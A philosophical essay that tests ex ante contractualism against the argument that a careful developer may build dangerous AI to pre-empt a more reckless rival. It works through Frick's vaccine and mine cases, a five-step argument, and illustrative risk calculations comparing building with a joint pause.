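# Does lowering everyone's risk justify building dangerous AI? The test of ex ante contractualism

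## Contractualism, risk and the argument for building first

Contractualism is a theory of what makes an act wrong. In the version the philosopher T. M. Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an act is wrong if the person doing it could not justify it to everyone else. The philosopher Johann Frick later developed ex ante contractualism, a version for acts with uncertain results. In this version, whether an act can be justified to someone depends on their prospects at the time of the choice, whatever happens to them afterwards.

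The theory bears on artificial intelligence because some developers of advanced AI think it might kill everyone. Some developers argue that it is still permissible to build it because a more reckless company or state would otherwise build something worse. Preemptive building means building a dangerous system in order to finish before such a rival does. If the developers are right about the rival, their building lowers the risk to every person alive, so it seems they could justify it to everyone.

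### Scanlon's test

The test applies to principles, which are general rules about what people may or must do. Suppose a doctor wants to let one patient die so that the patient's organs can save five others. A contractualist asks whether anyone could reasonably reject a rule that lets doctors in general do this. The act is wrong if every principle that would permit it is one that someone could reasonably reject.

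Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, describes how to test a principle by comparing it with the alternatives people could adopt instead. Each principle puts people in certain positions. A rule about organs, for example, affects patients, doctors and people waiting for a transplant. For each position, one works out what complaint a person in it would have and how strong it is, then compares the complaints. Scanlon holds that you cannot reasonably reject a principle for burdening you if every alternative would burden somebody else much more. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, describes the result as choosing whatever minimises the strongest individual complaint.

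Scanlon's test is whether a person *could reasonably* reject a principle, so simply objecting does not give anyone a veto. He judges this by the reasons that people in a given position generally have, setting aside one individual's peculiar tastes. An opinion poll for or against AI would therefore not by itself show whether building it is right or wrong.

The complaints also have to be personal. Each person can object to what a principle does to them, but cannot object that it makes the world worse overall. Human extinction therefore counts in the test only for its effects on particular people. Someone who thinks the end of the species would be a further loss, beyond the deaths, has to account for that loss in another part of ethics. Scanlon allows for this, since he offers contractualism as an account of what people owe to one another and accepts that morality includes more than that.

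Personal complaints can go beyond welfare, though, because a person can object to how a burden is assigned as well as to its size. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* contrasts a principle that assigns burdens by race with one that assigns the same burdens at random. Someone burdened under the racial principle loses no more than someone burdened at random, but has an extra complaint about the disrespect.

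Because each person speaks only for themselves, different people's complaints cannot be added together. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer, 2021) retells Scanlon's best-known illustration of this. Jones, a worker at a television station, has had an accident in the transmitter room and is suffering extremely painful electric shocks. The only way to save him is to interrupt the transmission for about fifteen minutes, and millions of people are watching a World Cup football match. If we could add up different people's gains and losses to outweigh one person's claim, which philosophers call *aggregation*, a large enough audience would justify leaving Jones where he is. Scanlon's test instead compares Jones with each viewer separately. Jones has a much stronger complaint than any viewer, who would miss only fifteen minutes of football, so one must stop the broadcast however large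 the audience is.

Comparing complaints one person at a time can give an awkward result. Suppose the tide has trapped five swimmers on one rock and a sixth on another, and a lifeguard has time to reach only one rock. All six have the same complaint against being left to drown, so the comparison is a tie, and tossing a coin seems right. Most people think the lifeguard should save the five. Some contractualists reply that the lone swimmer's claim cancels the claim of one of the five, and that ignoring the other four would treat them as if they were not there. Critics doubt that this avoids deciding by numbers. The dispute is unsettled, but a contractualist AI developer still cannot argue that the gamble is worthwhile simply because eight billion people stand to benefit, and must instead be able to justify it to each of them individually.

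### Why risk is a problem for the test

In the transmitter room, everyone knows who will suffer and how much, but real choices seldom come with that certainty. Rüger quotes the legal scholar Barbara Fried, who points out that "no conduct, judged ex ante, is certain to harm others", since even a gun held to someone's head may misfire. Hardly any conduct is certain to be harmless either, which creates a problem for the test.

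The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Bob, who lives in a large city and benefits from cars every day. He drives to work, and the shops he uses depend on other people's driving. One morning, while he is walking his dog, a careful and sober driver kills him in an accident that is nobody's fault. Bob's complaint against a principle permitting driving is that it led to his death, while each other resident's complaint against a ban is that it would make life less convenient. If the complaints are compared one at a time, Bob's is stronger, so driving is wrong.

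The same reasoning would rule out aviation and bridge building, because any slightly dangerous activity will kill somebody if enough people do it for long enough. A utilitarian, who judges acts by the total welfare they produce, can weigh the expected benefits against the expected deaths. A contractualist could avoid the problem by applying the theory only where harm is certain, but harm is so rarely certain that the theory would then apply to little of ordinary life.

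Contractualists have given two main answers, which differ over when we should imagine Bob making his complaint.

On the *ex post* view, complaints depend on how people fare in the outcomes that a principle may produce. If we can foresee that driving will kill someone, that person's complaint counts at full strength, even though nobody yet knows who it will be. Scanlon defended this view in 1998. He tried to allow for ordinary activities by arguing that people owe one another reasonable precautions rather than a guarantee of safety.

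On the *ex ante* view, a person's complaint depends on their prospects when the choice is made. As Suikkanen explains, a person multiplies each burden they might bear by its likelihood and adds up the results. A one-in-a-thousand chance of death then supports a complaint a thousandth as strong as a complaint against certain death. Before the accident, under a principle permitting driving, Bob has a very small chance of dying and is almost sure to enjoy the benefits, so he would have a hard time showing that it was reasonable to reject the principle.

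Scanlon has since adopted the ex ante view, and credits an early version of Frick's article with changing his mind. Most contractualists now hold either that view or a mixture of the ex ante and ex post views. Rüger finds the main argument for the ex ante view "very seductive" but rejects the view because of what it permits when someone is certain to be harmed.

### The argument in five steps

The argument for building a dangerous technology before someone worse does is older than AI. Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, finds it in a 1940 memorandum by the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls. They expected an atomic bomb to kill large numbers of civilians, which they thought might make it unsuitable for Britain to use. But they also thought that Germany might already be developing one and that no shelter would give effective protection on a large scale, and the best reply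 they saw was "a counter-threat with a similar weapon". The parallel with AI is imperfect, because a British bomb could deter Germany from using its own bomb without stopping Germany from having one, whereas the argument for preemptive building requires the first AI system to prevent the second.

Anthropic, a leading AI company, defends its existence in similar terms. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out Anthropic's intentions for its AI model, describes the company's position as "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building the technology would deprive humanity of its benefits or place AI in the hands of authoritarian powers, though he also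 called building too fast reckless. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he added that a company building carefully could make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be without that company.

In contractualist terms, the argument looks like this:

1. If the careful developer does not build the system, a rival will.
2. The rival's system would be more dangerous than the careful developer's.
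3. By building first, the careful developer lowers each person's risk of being killed.
4. If an act gives every person better prospects than any alternative would, the agent can justify it to every person.
5. So the careful developer may build.

This argument is starker than anything Amodei says. In the November essay he denies that his strategy means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". He hopes that a careful company will show that responsible practices are possible, and that competition for staff and customers will then push other companies to adopt them. In that case the rival carries on and becomes safer, so premise 3 could be true even if nobody builds AI before the rival does. Amodei also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The five-step version is worth examining because it makes the moral claim easy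 to see, and because a developer could accept it without sharing his hopes about competition.

In an example with invented figures, a careful developer and a more reckless rival can each build a powerful AI system. If the careful developer holds back, the rival builds a system with a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone. If the careful developer builds first, the rival stops, and the careful developer's system has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone.

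If a person's complaint against certain death has a strength of 100, then on the ex ante test a principle that requires the careful developer to hold back leaves that person with a complaint of 20, and a principle that permits building leaves them with a complaint of 10. The starting figure may differ from person to person, since a child has more life to lose than someone of ninety, but building halves the complaint whatever the figure is. Provided nothing else in their lives changes for the worse, no one does better under the principle that requires holding back. The developer can offer each person the justification that Rüger formulates for the ex ante view, "we did what was in your own best interest".

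The contractualist argument for building doesn't depend on adding up harms across people. A utilitarian might add them up and observe that, with eight billion people alive, building cuts expected deaths from 1.6 billion to 800 million. Much of contractualism's appeal is that it protects individuals from being sacrificed for the general good, yet here it seems to allow a company to take a one-in-ten risk of killing everyone.

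It is hard to say how far the 10 per cent is from anyone's real estimate. Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, reproduces a post from September 2026 in which Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. This was a personal estimate, and it covered AI from reckless and careful developers alike. Hubinger was responding to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and accused both that company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, worries less about extinction than about people using AI to oppress and kill other people. Such harm would affect some people and spare others, whereas in the example either everyone dies or no one does. This helps the developer's case, because each person's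 own risk then equals the overall risk of catastrophe, and lowering one lowers the other. If the harm would fall on only some people, the total risk could fall while some people's own risk rose.

### Where the argument could fail

Premise 4 is the moral claim, and it has to come first because without it the facts about rivals would not show that the developer may build. It does not follow directly from Scanlon's test, because the test lets people complain about how a burden reaches them, while premise 4 concerns only their prospects. In defending the ex ante view, Frick tries to show that when everyone's prospects improve, no one still has a complaint strong enough to reject the principle.

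Premise 1 raises the question of which baseline we should compare with people's prospects if the careful developer builds. The example includes only two options. If the careful developer could also bring about an outcome in which neither party builds, or both go slower, a 10 per cent chance of death might be a poor option by comparison. Amodei thinks a pause is infeasible but wants companies and governments to agree on a slower pace.

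Premises 2 and 3 are factual claims, so they need evidence that the rival's system is more dangerous and that building first stops the rival. Building first might instead spur the rival on. The evidence also has to show that each person gains on balance. A lower chance of being killed by AI is only one part of a person's prospects, and losses elsewhere could outweigh it.

Even if all four premises hold, the form of the test raises a problem for the conclusion. Contractualists assess general principles, so a principle that permits the careful developer to build also permits every developer in the same position, and the rival may sincerely believe that it is the careful one. The risks that developers are each permitted to run separately could add up to a total risk that nobody would accept.

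The ex post critics again challenge premise 4. Their strongest cases involve risks that are certain to harm some people and spare the rest, so a separate argument is needed to show whether their objection still holds when everyone would die together. Time also complicates the step from premise 4 to the conclusion, because a developer trains, tests and releases a system over months or years and learns along the way. Frick requires that each step of a risky plan be justifiable to everyone when the agent takes it, so a justification that holds when training starts may no longer hold at release. Even if a developer is permitted to proceed at every stage, it might still owe something, such as safeguards or compensation, to the people who never agreed to the risk.

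## Why an act in everyone's interest seems justified to everyone

The main case for the ex ante view rests on a medical example. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, imagines a virus that will kill one million young children unless we vaccinate them. We can produce only one kind of vaccine, and every child will receive it. The question is which vaccine we could justify to every child.

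### One million children and three vaccines

Vaccine 1 saves every child's life, but the virus still permanently paralyses one of each child's legs. Vaccine 2 gives each child, independently, a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1 per cent chance of getting no protection and dying. Vaccine 3 fully protects 999,000 children but doesn't work for the other 1,000 because of their genes, and we know who those 1,000 are. Frick discusses the second and third vaccines in separate cases, while Rüger presents all three together, which makes them easier to compare.

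Vaccines 2 and 3 lead to about the same number of deaths. We should expect Vaccine 2 to fail about 1,000 children, and the chance that it fails none is less than 1 in 10^400. But Frick thinks the two groups of victims are in very different positions when we choose. He calls the children who die under Vaccine 2 *luckless*, because each had an excellent chance of survival but died anyway. He calls those who die under Vaccine 3 *doomed*, because they never had a chance and we could tell their parents so beforehand.

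Rüger gives a life in full health a value of 10, life with one paralysed leg 8, and death 0. He admits that the 8 is arbitrary. On that scale, the vaccines compare as follows.

| | Prospects before the choice | Worst outcome for any child |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine 1 | 8 for every child | 8 |
| Vaccine 2 | 9.99 for every child | 0 |
| Vaccine 3 | 0 for 1,000 known children, 10 for the rest | 0 |

Nothing is uncertain in a choice between Vaccines 1 and 3, so the ex ante and ex post views agree. A doomed child loses 8 if we choose Vaccine 3, because that child would otherwise live with one paralysed leg. Any other child loses 2 if we choose Vaccine 1. The doomed child has the stronger complaint, so we should choose Vaccine 1, although 999,000 children would do better with Vaccine 3.

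The views disagree about Vaccines 1 and 2. An ex post contractualist considers the outcome, in which some child will have died who could have lived with a paralysed leg. That child has the same complaint of 8 against Vaccine 2, so the ex post contractualist again favours Vaccine 1. An ex ante contractualist considers each child's present prospects, which are 9.99 under Vaccine 2 and 8 under Vaccine 1. Every child therefore has a complaint of 1.99 against Vaccine 1 and none against Vaccine 2.

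Between Vaccines 2 and 3, the ex ante view again favours Vaccine 2, since it gives the children who would die under Vaccine 3 a chance to live, at very little added risk to each of the others. Rüger thinks an ex post contractualist would probably be indifferent between the two. Frick considers this indifference a serious fault because it implies that leaving known children to die is no worse than giving every child very good odds.

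Many people will share his preference for Vaccine 2 over Vaccine 1. Suikkanen points out that we already accept immunising children against serious but non-fatal diseases, even though we know the immunisation may kill a few of them.

### Choosing for a single child

Frick's main argument for the ex ante view begins with a version of the case in which Ann is the only child with the virus and we care only about what is best for her. Vaccine 1 offers her life with a paralysed leg, which Rüger values at 8. Vaccine 2 has an expected value of 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 0 = 9.99. We should give her Vaccine 2, even if we think Rüger's figure of 8 is much too low, because Vaccine 1 would be better for her only if life with a paralysed leg were worth more than 9.99.

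The calculation for Ann does not change when we include the other 999,999 children, and the same calculation holds for each of them. So if caring only about Ann would lead us to choose Vaccine 2, caring about each child separately would lead us to choose it too. Afterwards we could tell any child, or the parents of any child who had died, that we had done what was best for that child on the evidence we had. We could not have said this to any of them if we had chosen Vaccine 1.

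The general rule behind this reasoning is the *ex ante Pareto principle*: if one option gives every person a higher expected benefit than every other option, we should choose it. The principle is named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who compared states of society by asking whether anyone could gain without someone else losing. We compare each person's prospects under one option only with their own prospects under the others, so we never have to add Ann's gains to anyone else's.

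The number of deaths still matters, because if a vaccine fails more children out of a million, each child's own odds are worse. This is what Frick means by counting the numbers without aggregating. But the principle can permit a great many deaths. On Rüger's scale, a vaccine with a 19 per cent chance of failing each child would still offer prospects of 8.1, slightly better than Vaccine 1, and we should expect 190,000 children to die. Anyone who finds that appalling can reply that life with a paralysed leg is worth far more than 8. If it is worth 9.9, the highest acceptable risk falls to 1 per cent, which still means about 10,000 deaths. The acceptable number of deaths therefore depends heavily on how we compare disability with death, a difficulty that is easy to miss in Frick's example because the risk is only one in a thousand.

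#### The certain loss

Ex post contractualists object that Ann alone might well have survived, whereas in a group of a million some child is sure to die. Suikkanen attributes the best-known version of the objection to the philosopher Sophia Reibetanz Moreau, who argues that we know there will be a victim, and that not knowing who it will be is no reason to discount the victim's complaint.

Frick answers with another single child, Clara, who chooses Vaccine 2 for herself. It fails and she dies, but she has no grounds for complaint because her choice was sensible. Now suppose that Clara is one of the million, with the same odds and the same bad luck. On the ex post view, she now has a complaint, yet the only difference is that other children would have died even if she had lived. That is a fact about them, and contractualism allows Clara to complain only about what happens to her. Frick concludes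 that the ex post view adds up different people's complaints after all, taking them from different possible outcomes.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the presence of other children strengthens Clara's complaint. It is less effective against someone who thinks that a child who dies always has a full-strength complaint, and that the only difference with a million children is that we know in advance some child will have one. But that critic has to say that Ann would have had the same complaint if we had given her Vaccine 2 when she was our only patient and she had died, and it is hard to see what else we should have done for her.

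Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, argue against the Pareto principle in a different way. They consider choices between a policy that gives everyone slightly better prospects and one that leaves the worst off much better off in the end. One of their examples is the US Preventive Services Task Force's 2009 decision about recommending mammograms. In the vaccine case, their argument is that if we knew which children would be unlucky, we would treat them as doomed and choose Vaccine 1, whoever they were. So we already know what we would choose with full information, and it would be odd to choose differently merely because we don't know who they are.

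An ex ante contractualist therefore has to hold that ignorance can make a moral difference, and Frick accepts this. His probabilities are *epistemic*, meaning they describe how likely something is given what we know. He considers a vaccine that is already certain to be useless to some children because of their genes, when only a very expensive test could identify those children. In a passage that Rüger quotes, he says we could still justify the vaccine to every child, given "justifiable limits on the resources we can be expected to expend" on finding out more. If the test were cheap, we could not justify the vaccine this way without first running the test.

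Rüger denies that not knowing who will be harmed could matter this much, and Steuwer would use *objective* probability, which depends on the state of the world. On that approach, a child whose genes guarantee the harm is certain to suffer it, whether or not anyone has tested her. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that a related difficulty arises because the principle itself is not completely defined. Ann's prospects may look excellent when we think of her as Ann but hopeless when we think of her as the child with the unlucky gene, even if Ann is that child. The paper recommends a stricter reading, on which an option is better for everyone only if it is better however we identify people.

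### What the careful developer could say

The careful developer in the running example could offer any person alive the same kind of justification: "If we had held back, you would have had a one in five chance of dying. We could bring that down to one in ten, so we did."

The single-person argument seems to apply directly. If Ann were the only person either system could kill, and these were the only two options, someone who cared only about Ann would tell the careful developer to build. Her prospects are the same when everyone else is also at risk. Each child's vaccine works or fails separately, whereas a single event decides whether everybody on Earth lives or dies. But the argument relied only on each child's prospects, not on whether the children's fates were independent.

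A more obvious difference is that the vaccine rescues children from a virus that already exists, whereas the careful developer would be creating a system that might itself kill people. This could make a difference under Scanlon's test, because a person can object to how a harm comes about as well as to how likely it is. But it need not be decisive, since we let doctors give a child an injection that might kill the child when going without it is more dangerous. For the developer's case to be similar, its rival's system would have to be coming whatever the developer does, as the disease is.

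A company might also build the system mainly to make money, and it would then be misleading to say that it acted for Ann's sake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Scanlon argued in a later book, *Moral Dimensions* (2008), that an agent's intentions do not directly settle whether an act is permissible. On his view, whatever a doctor's motive, the doctor may give a dying patient the only drug that will relieve severe pain, even though it will also kill the patient. So a profit motive would not by itself defeat the developer's justification. But Scanlon allows that intentions help us predict how someone will carry out an act, and a company that profits from building has a reason to convince itself that the risk is only 10 per cent.

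Frick's remark about the expensive test suggests how hard the developer must look for evidence to support its figures. Suppose it could run an evaluation that would show whether its system was much more dangerous than it believed. If the cost was reasonable and it chose not to run the evaluation, it could hardly tell people afterwards that it had acted in their interests on the evidence available.

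The Pareto principle also supports a stronger conclusion than the developer needs. The five-step argument concludes that the careful developer *may* build, but the principle is about what we *should* choose. If these were the only two options and everybody's prospects were better under building, the developer would be obliged to build, and a company that refused on grounds of conscience would be doing wrong. Some people will accept this, since it would be wrong to withhold Vaccine 2 from the children. Others will take it as a sign that something besides prospects must count, such as an engineer's objection to being made to work on a machine that might kill everyone. Scanlon's test can take account of that objection because it is personal. The Pareto principle leaves it out unless we count the engineer's unwilling work as a loss in the engineer's own prospects.

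### How Scanlon changed his position

Scanlon had held the ex post view since a 1982 essay. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (pages 208–209), he rejected the ex ante view because he worried about rules that are good for everyone in advance but terrible for a few people later. Suikkanen describes a rule that would subject a tiny, randomly chosen minority to painful and dangerous medical experiments without their consent. If the experiments led to enough cures, the rule could improve everyone's prospects. The ex ante view seems to permit this rule, which almost everyone finds monstrous. Frick tries to exclude such rules with the decomposition test, because nobody could justify the experiment to an unwilling subject when carrying it out.

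By 2012 other contractualists were arguing that the ex post view was worse. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (James 2012) presents the choice as a dilemma. The ex post view condemns the risks in most public policy. But on the ex ante view, people can object only on the basis of their prospects, and it is then unclear how contractualism differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which adds up everyone's expected gains and losses.

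James prefers the second option, partly because people have to be able to use a moral principle when they act, with the information they have at the time. He suggests that the risk of killing someone on one careful drive to the shops may be too small for you to take into account, while a regulator who can see the pattern over thousands of such drives may have to act on it. On the ex post view, whether you acted rightly depends on the unknown facts, so one of two equally careful drivers could have done wrong merely because a pedestrian stepped out in front of their car. On James's view, an injured person's objection is that you acted when you were in a position to know that someone in that situation would probably get hurt.

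The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same worry about cost-benefit analysis. If everyone faces the same pattern of risks and benefits, whatever is best for each person's prospects is also best for the total, so the ex ante view and utilitarianism will recommend the same acts. In the running example, everyone does face the same pattern. The economist John Harsanyi used a related idea to support utilitarianism. He argued that a rational person with an equal chance of being anybody in society would choose the arrangement with the highest average welfare.

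James denies that contractualism leads to Harsanyi's conclusion. He allows officials to use rules that add up costs and benefits, but only if everyone benefits in prospect and nobody has a reasonable complaint against the risks they are exposed to. He thinks the medical lottery could fail the second condition even if it improved everyone's chances, since people's interest in controlling their own bodies may rule out justifying the lottery by the lives it would save.

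James's view therefore does not fully support the careful developer. Premise 4 of the argument for building treats better prospects for everyone as sufficient justification, but James does not. Suppose a person complains that a private company exposed them to a one-in-ten chance of death. The company can reply that the chance would otherwise have been one in five. On James's version of the ex ante view, the company must also show that the complaint is unreasonable.

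Frick's ideas were circulating before his article came out in 2015. James credits an unpublished manuscript of Frick's. The ideas also lay behind Scanlon's argument in *Reply to Zofia Stemplowska* (2013) that we should sometimes assess a risk of harm ex ante, a change from his earlier work. Scanlon was defending his account of responsibility, on which a person's complaint about a burden is weaker if that person had a good opportunity to avoid it, against a counterexample from the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve. He concluded that the counterexample exposed a problem with how contractualism handles risk but did not undermine his account of responsibility.

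The word "sometimes" is compatible with a mixed view, on which we should judge some risks by people's prospects and others by what happens to them. A developer who appeals to Scanlon's change of mind would still have to explain why we should judge a risk of killing everyone by people's prospects.

### When people's prospects conflict

The Pareto principle applies only when one option is better for everybody. Frick illustrates this with a case in which a mine shaft has collapsed on a miner, Gareth, who will almost certainly die within days unless we rescue him. The rescue would use up all our money. We could instead spend it on making the mine safer, which would cut the risk of a fatal accident from 3 per cent to 1 per cent for each of the 100 other people who work there. We would expect the improvements to save two lives, but Gareth would die.

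Rescue is better for Gareth and prevention is better for each of the others, so we have to compare their complaints. If a complaint against certain death has a strength of 100, Gareth has a complaint of about 100 against prevention. Each of the other miners has a complaint of 2 against rescue, because it leaves that miner's risk two percentage points higher than prevention would. Gareth's complaint is by far the strongest, so on the ex ante view we should rescue him. Frick agrees. If we had to choose between saving Gareth and lowering one other miner's risk, we would save Gareth, and Frick denies that 99 more complaints of the same size should change our minds.

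He also thinks the ex post view gets this case wrong. On that view, we would expect two miners to die, each with a complaint as strong as Gareth's, and the larger number would break the tie. Rüger replies that we don't know that two miners will die. The improvements have about a 27 per cent chance of saving exactly two people and about a 60 per cent chance of saving at least two. So there is about a 40 per cent chance that abandoning Gareth would save one person or nobody, and a sensible ex post contractualist could take that into account.

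The ex ante view runs into trouble when the mine is larger. With 1,000 other workers, we would expect prevention to save 20 lives. With a million, as in the version Suikkanen discusses, we would expect it to save 20,000. Each worker still has a complaint of only 2, so on this view we should still rescue Gareth. Frick could count the numbers in the vaccination case without aggregating because more deaths meant worse odds for every child. His method fails in the mine because adding workers increases the number of deaths without changing each worker's odds.

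Frick admits that his theory "goes too far" here (quoted in Rüger). He therefore accepts that contractualism is only one of the things that make acts right or wrong. We may owe it to Gareth to rescue him, yet doing so may be wrong, all things considered, because of "a much greater loss of life" among the others. This is a form of *pluralism*, the view that morality contains several independent principles. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, had reached a similar conclusion about public health, where helping the people at greatest risk can mean saving fewer people overall. He thought ex ante contractualism fitted many of our judgements about such cases but might be unable to fit them all.

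Rüger finds Frick's remedy ad hoc. Scanlon means contractualism to cover everything people owe to one another, but Frick brings in other principles within that area whenever he dislikes what contractualism implies. Rüger points out that defenders of the ex post view could rescue it in the same way. They could say that in principle we ought to choose Vaccine 1, but that we should choose Vaccine 2 because a million children with paralysed legs would be too great a loss of well-being. If each side can appeal to total well-being whenever it needs to, we can no longer use the cases to decide which side is right, and contractualism itself may be contributing very little.

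The complaint is partly fair. Pluralism is not suspicious in itself, since most people think both that Gareth has a special claim and that 20,000 lives would outweigh it. But Frick does not explain when the other principles take precedence, or tie the change to a particular number of deaths, so we have to rely on our own judgement in the cases where we wanted a theory.

Suikkanen thinks a modified ex post view can do better. Gareth can object that he died and also that nobody came to help him, which gives him a stronger complaint than a miner who later dies in an ordinary accident. But if we always spent our money on rescues and never on safety, everyone would live with a serious risk, and the miners who died could object to that risk as well as to their deaths. In the largest mine, such a miner's complaint could outweigh Gareth's. The view then gives the right answer in both cases without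 relying on anything outside contractualism. But it does so by letting us decide how strong a complaint each risk supports, and Suikkanen acknowledges that some version of the view will match whatever verdicts we start with. Rüger's worry about a theory that can fit anything seems to apply here too.

*Can Contractualism Be Saved?* criticises the whole approach more harshly, arguing that the ex ante view works only in a few stylised cases that seldom arise in real life. The running example may well be one of them. It stipulates two options, known probabilities and a danger everyone shares equally. Under those conditions, pluralism makes no difference to the result, because building also halves the expected number of deaths.

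Suppose instead that building would raise one group's chance of death from 20 to 35 per cent and lower everyone else's from 20 to 10, perhaps because the group lives where the careful developer's system would do the most damage. Each member of the group would have a complaint of 15 points against building, and everyone else would have a complaint of 10 points against holding back. The ex ante view would forbid the developer to build, even if the group contained a dozen people and eight billion others stood to gain. Like Frick in the larger mine, the developer could reply that so many lives must count for something. But it would be relying on the total, and it could no longer tell those twelve people that it had acted in their interests.

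## Choosing what building is compared with

We cannot use the ex ante test to judge whether a 10 per cent risk of death is acceptable until we know what else the developer could do. If the alternative is a rival's system with a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, the careful developer's system raises each person's chance of survival by 10 percentage points. But it lowers that chance by 8 points if the alternative is that both parties stop and the risk falls to 2 per cent.

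Whether it is wrong to use one of Frick's vaccines depends on the alternatives in the same way. Using Vaccine 3, which does nothing for 1,000 known children, is wrong when Vaccine 1 is available. But if Vaccine 3 is the only vaccine we can make, those children will die whatever we do. None of them loses anything if we use it, and it would be absurd to withhold it from the other 999,000.

The ex ante Pareto principle therefore supports building only if building is better than *every* other option. Premises 1 to 3 of the argument for building compare it only with standing aside while the rival builds. If they are true, building is better than standing aside, but a third option might be better still. The principle would then require the developer to take that option, even though building would have halved everyone's risk.

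### Adding a joint pause

One obvious option is to compare building with a joint pause, in which the careful developer and the rival both stop. The careful developer cannot bring this about alone, but it can refrain from building and press for a pause by lobbying governments and negotiating with the rival, though the attempt may fail.

Suppose that a successful pause leaves a 2 per cent chance that AI kills everyone, since somebody might cheat. If the attempt fails, the rival builds and the risk is 20 per cent. If *p* is the probability that the attempt succeeds, each person's risk in per cent is:

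2*p* + 20(1 − *p*) = 20 − 18*p*

Building leaves each person with a risk of 10 per cent, so it is better for each person only when:

10 < 20 − 18*p*, which means *p* < 10/18, or about 56 per cent

If a pause has a 30 per cent chance of success, pressing for one leaves everyone with a risk of 14.6 per cent, and the developer should build. If the chance is 70 per cent, the risk falls to 7.4 per cent, and the developer should not build.

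The chance of success a pause needs to be better than building depends heavily on the assumed risks. If a pause only postponed the danger and left a risk of 8 per cent, it would need more than an 83 per cent chance of success. If the careful developer's own system had a 15 per cent chance of killing everyone, a pause would need only a 28 per cent chance. So a developer that believes its system carries a 10 per cent risk, when the evidence supports 15, will think a pause needs twice the chance of success it actually needs. The developer's profit motive could also bias its estimate of the odds of a political agreement.

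### Leaving out the costly options

A developer might leave an option out of the comparison because choosing it would make the company lose money or its lead. In his November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". If a pause is infeasible, *p* is low. If it is undesirable because people would lose the benefits of AI, those losses belong in each person's prospects. Expense to the company is a separate objection, and it doesn't make a pause unavailable.

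One such option is to press for a pause while staying ready to build if the attempt fails. Suppose the delay leaves less time for safety work, so building later carries a 12 per cent risk, but the rival does not finish in the meantime. Each person's risk is then 2*p* + 12(1 − *p*), or 12 − 10*p*, which is below 10 whenever the pause has more than a 20 per cent chance of success. A developer that considers only building now or giving up for good would need a 56 per cent chance of success before holding back.

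The calculation should include the option of staying ready, though the developer can reply that this is hard to do. It would have to keep its engineers, chips and investors while selling less. The rival might see the preparations and refuse to stop, or might finish first. These are good reasons to use less favorable figures for the option.

Developers could also choose among many speeds between building now and stopping. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since slowed down on its own. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and it has delayed part of the training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days.

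The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) thinks this is far too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he compares Anthropic to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who offers to slow down to 85 when the only safe thing to do is stop. But the analogy leaves out the rival on which the developer's case depends. If the rival will build dangerous AI anyway, people will not be safe even if the developer stops.

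A developer could also say that its own costs count. "Everybody" includes its founder and staff, so if an option would ruin them, it is not better for everybody, and the Pareto principle no longer settles the matter. We then have to look for the strongest individual complaint. Suppose that a precaution would bankrupt the company but lower everyone's risk from 10 to 9.9 per cent. We would expect it to save eight million lives, yet if the company left it out, each person could complain of only an extra 0.1 percentage points of risk, and a founder who would lose everything by taking it might have a stronger complaint. Frick's larger mine raises the same problem, since most people would say that the company should take the precaution.

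The reply is weaker when the alternative to building is a pause with a good chance of success. If that chance is 70 per cent, building adds 2.6 percentage points to each person's risk of death. Few people would accept that risk to save their employer, so it is hard to see how an employee's lost job could outweigh it.

### A race the developer helped to speed up

The example treats the rival's 20 per cent as fixed, but the rival may be hurrying because the careful developer is ahead. Amodei thinks a leading company can do more to improve its competitors' practices, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's strategy leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices. He thinks the harm from the racing outweighs the benefit of the copying, because he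 considers even the best of those practices inadequate.

Suppose that, if the careful developer had never existed, its rival would have worked more slowly and built a system with an 8 per cent chance of killing everyone. Competition raised that chance to 20 per cent, and the careful developer lowers it to 10 per cent by building first. It can truthfully tell people that it has halved their risk, but their risk is still 2 percentage points higher than if the developer had never existed.

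The developer can reply that it cannot undo its entry into the race. It can now build, hold back or press for a pause, and who made the race so fast doesn't change people's prospects under each option. Similarly, a driver who has carelessly knocked down a pedestrian should still drive the pedestrian to hospital if no ambulance can come. This seems right about today's choice, but it doesn't justify the earlier one. Otherwise a company could enter a race, make it more dangerous, and then cite the danger as its reason for carrying on. We have to judge the decision to enter by the prospects people had at that time.

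Amodei also has an answer to the objection about entering the field. He claims that a careful company lowers the overall risk compared with a world without the company, which is the right baseline for the decision to enter. In the example, this would mean that the rival working alone would have built something with more than a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. If the evidence supports his claim, the objection fails.

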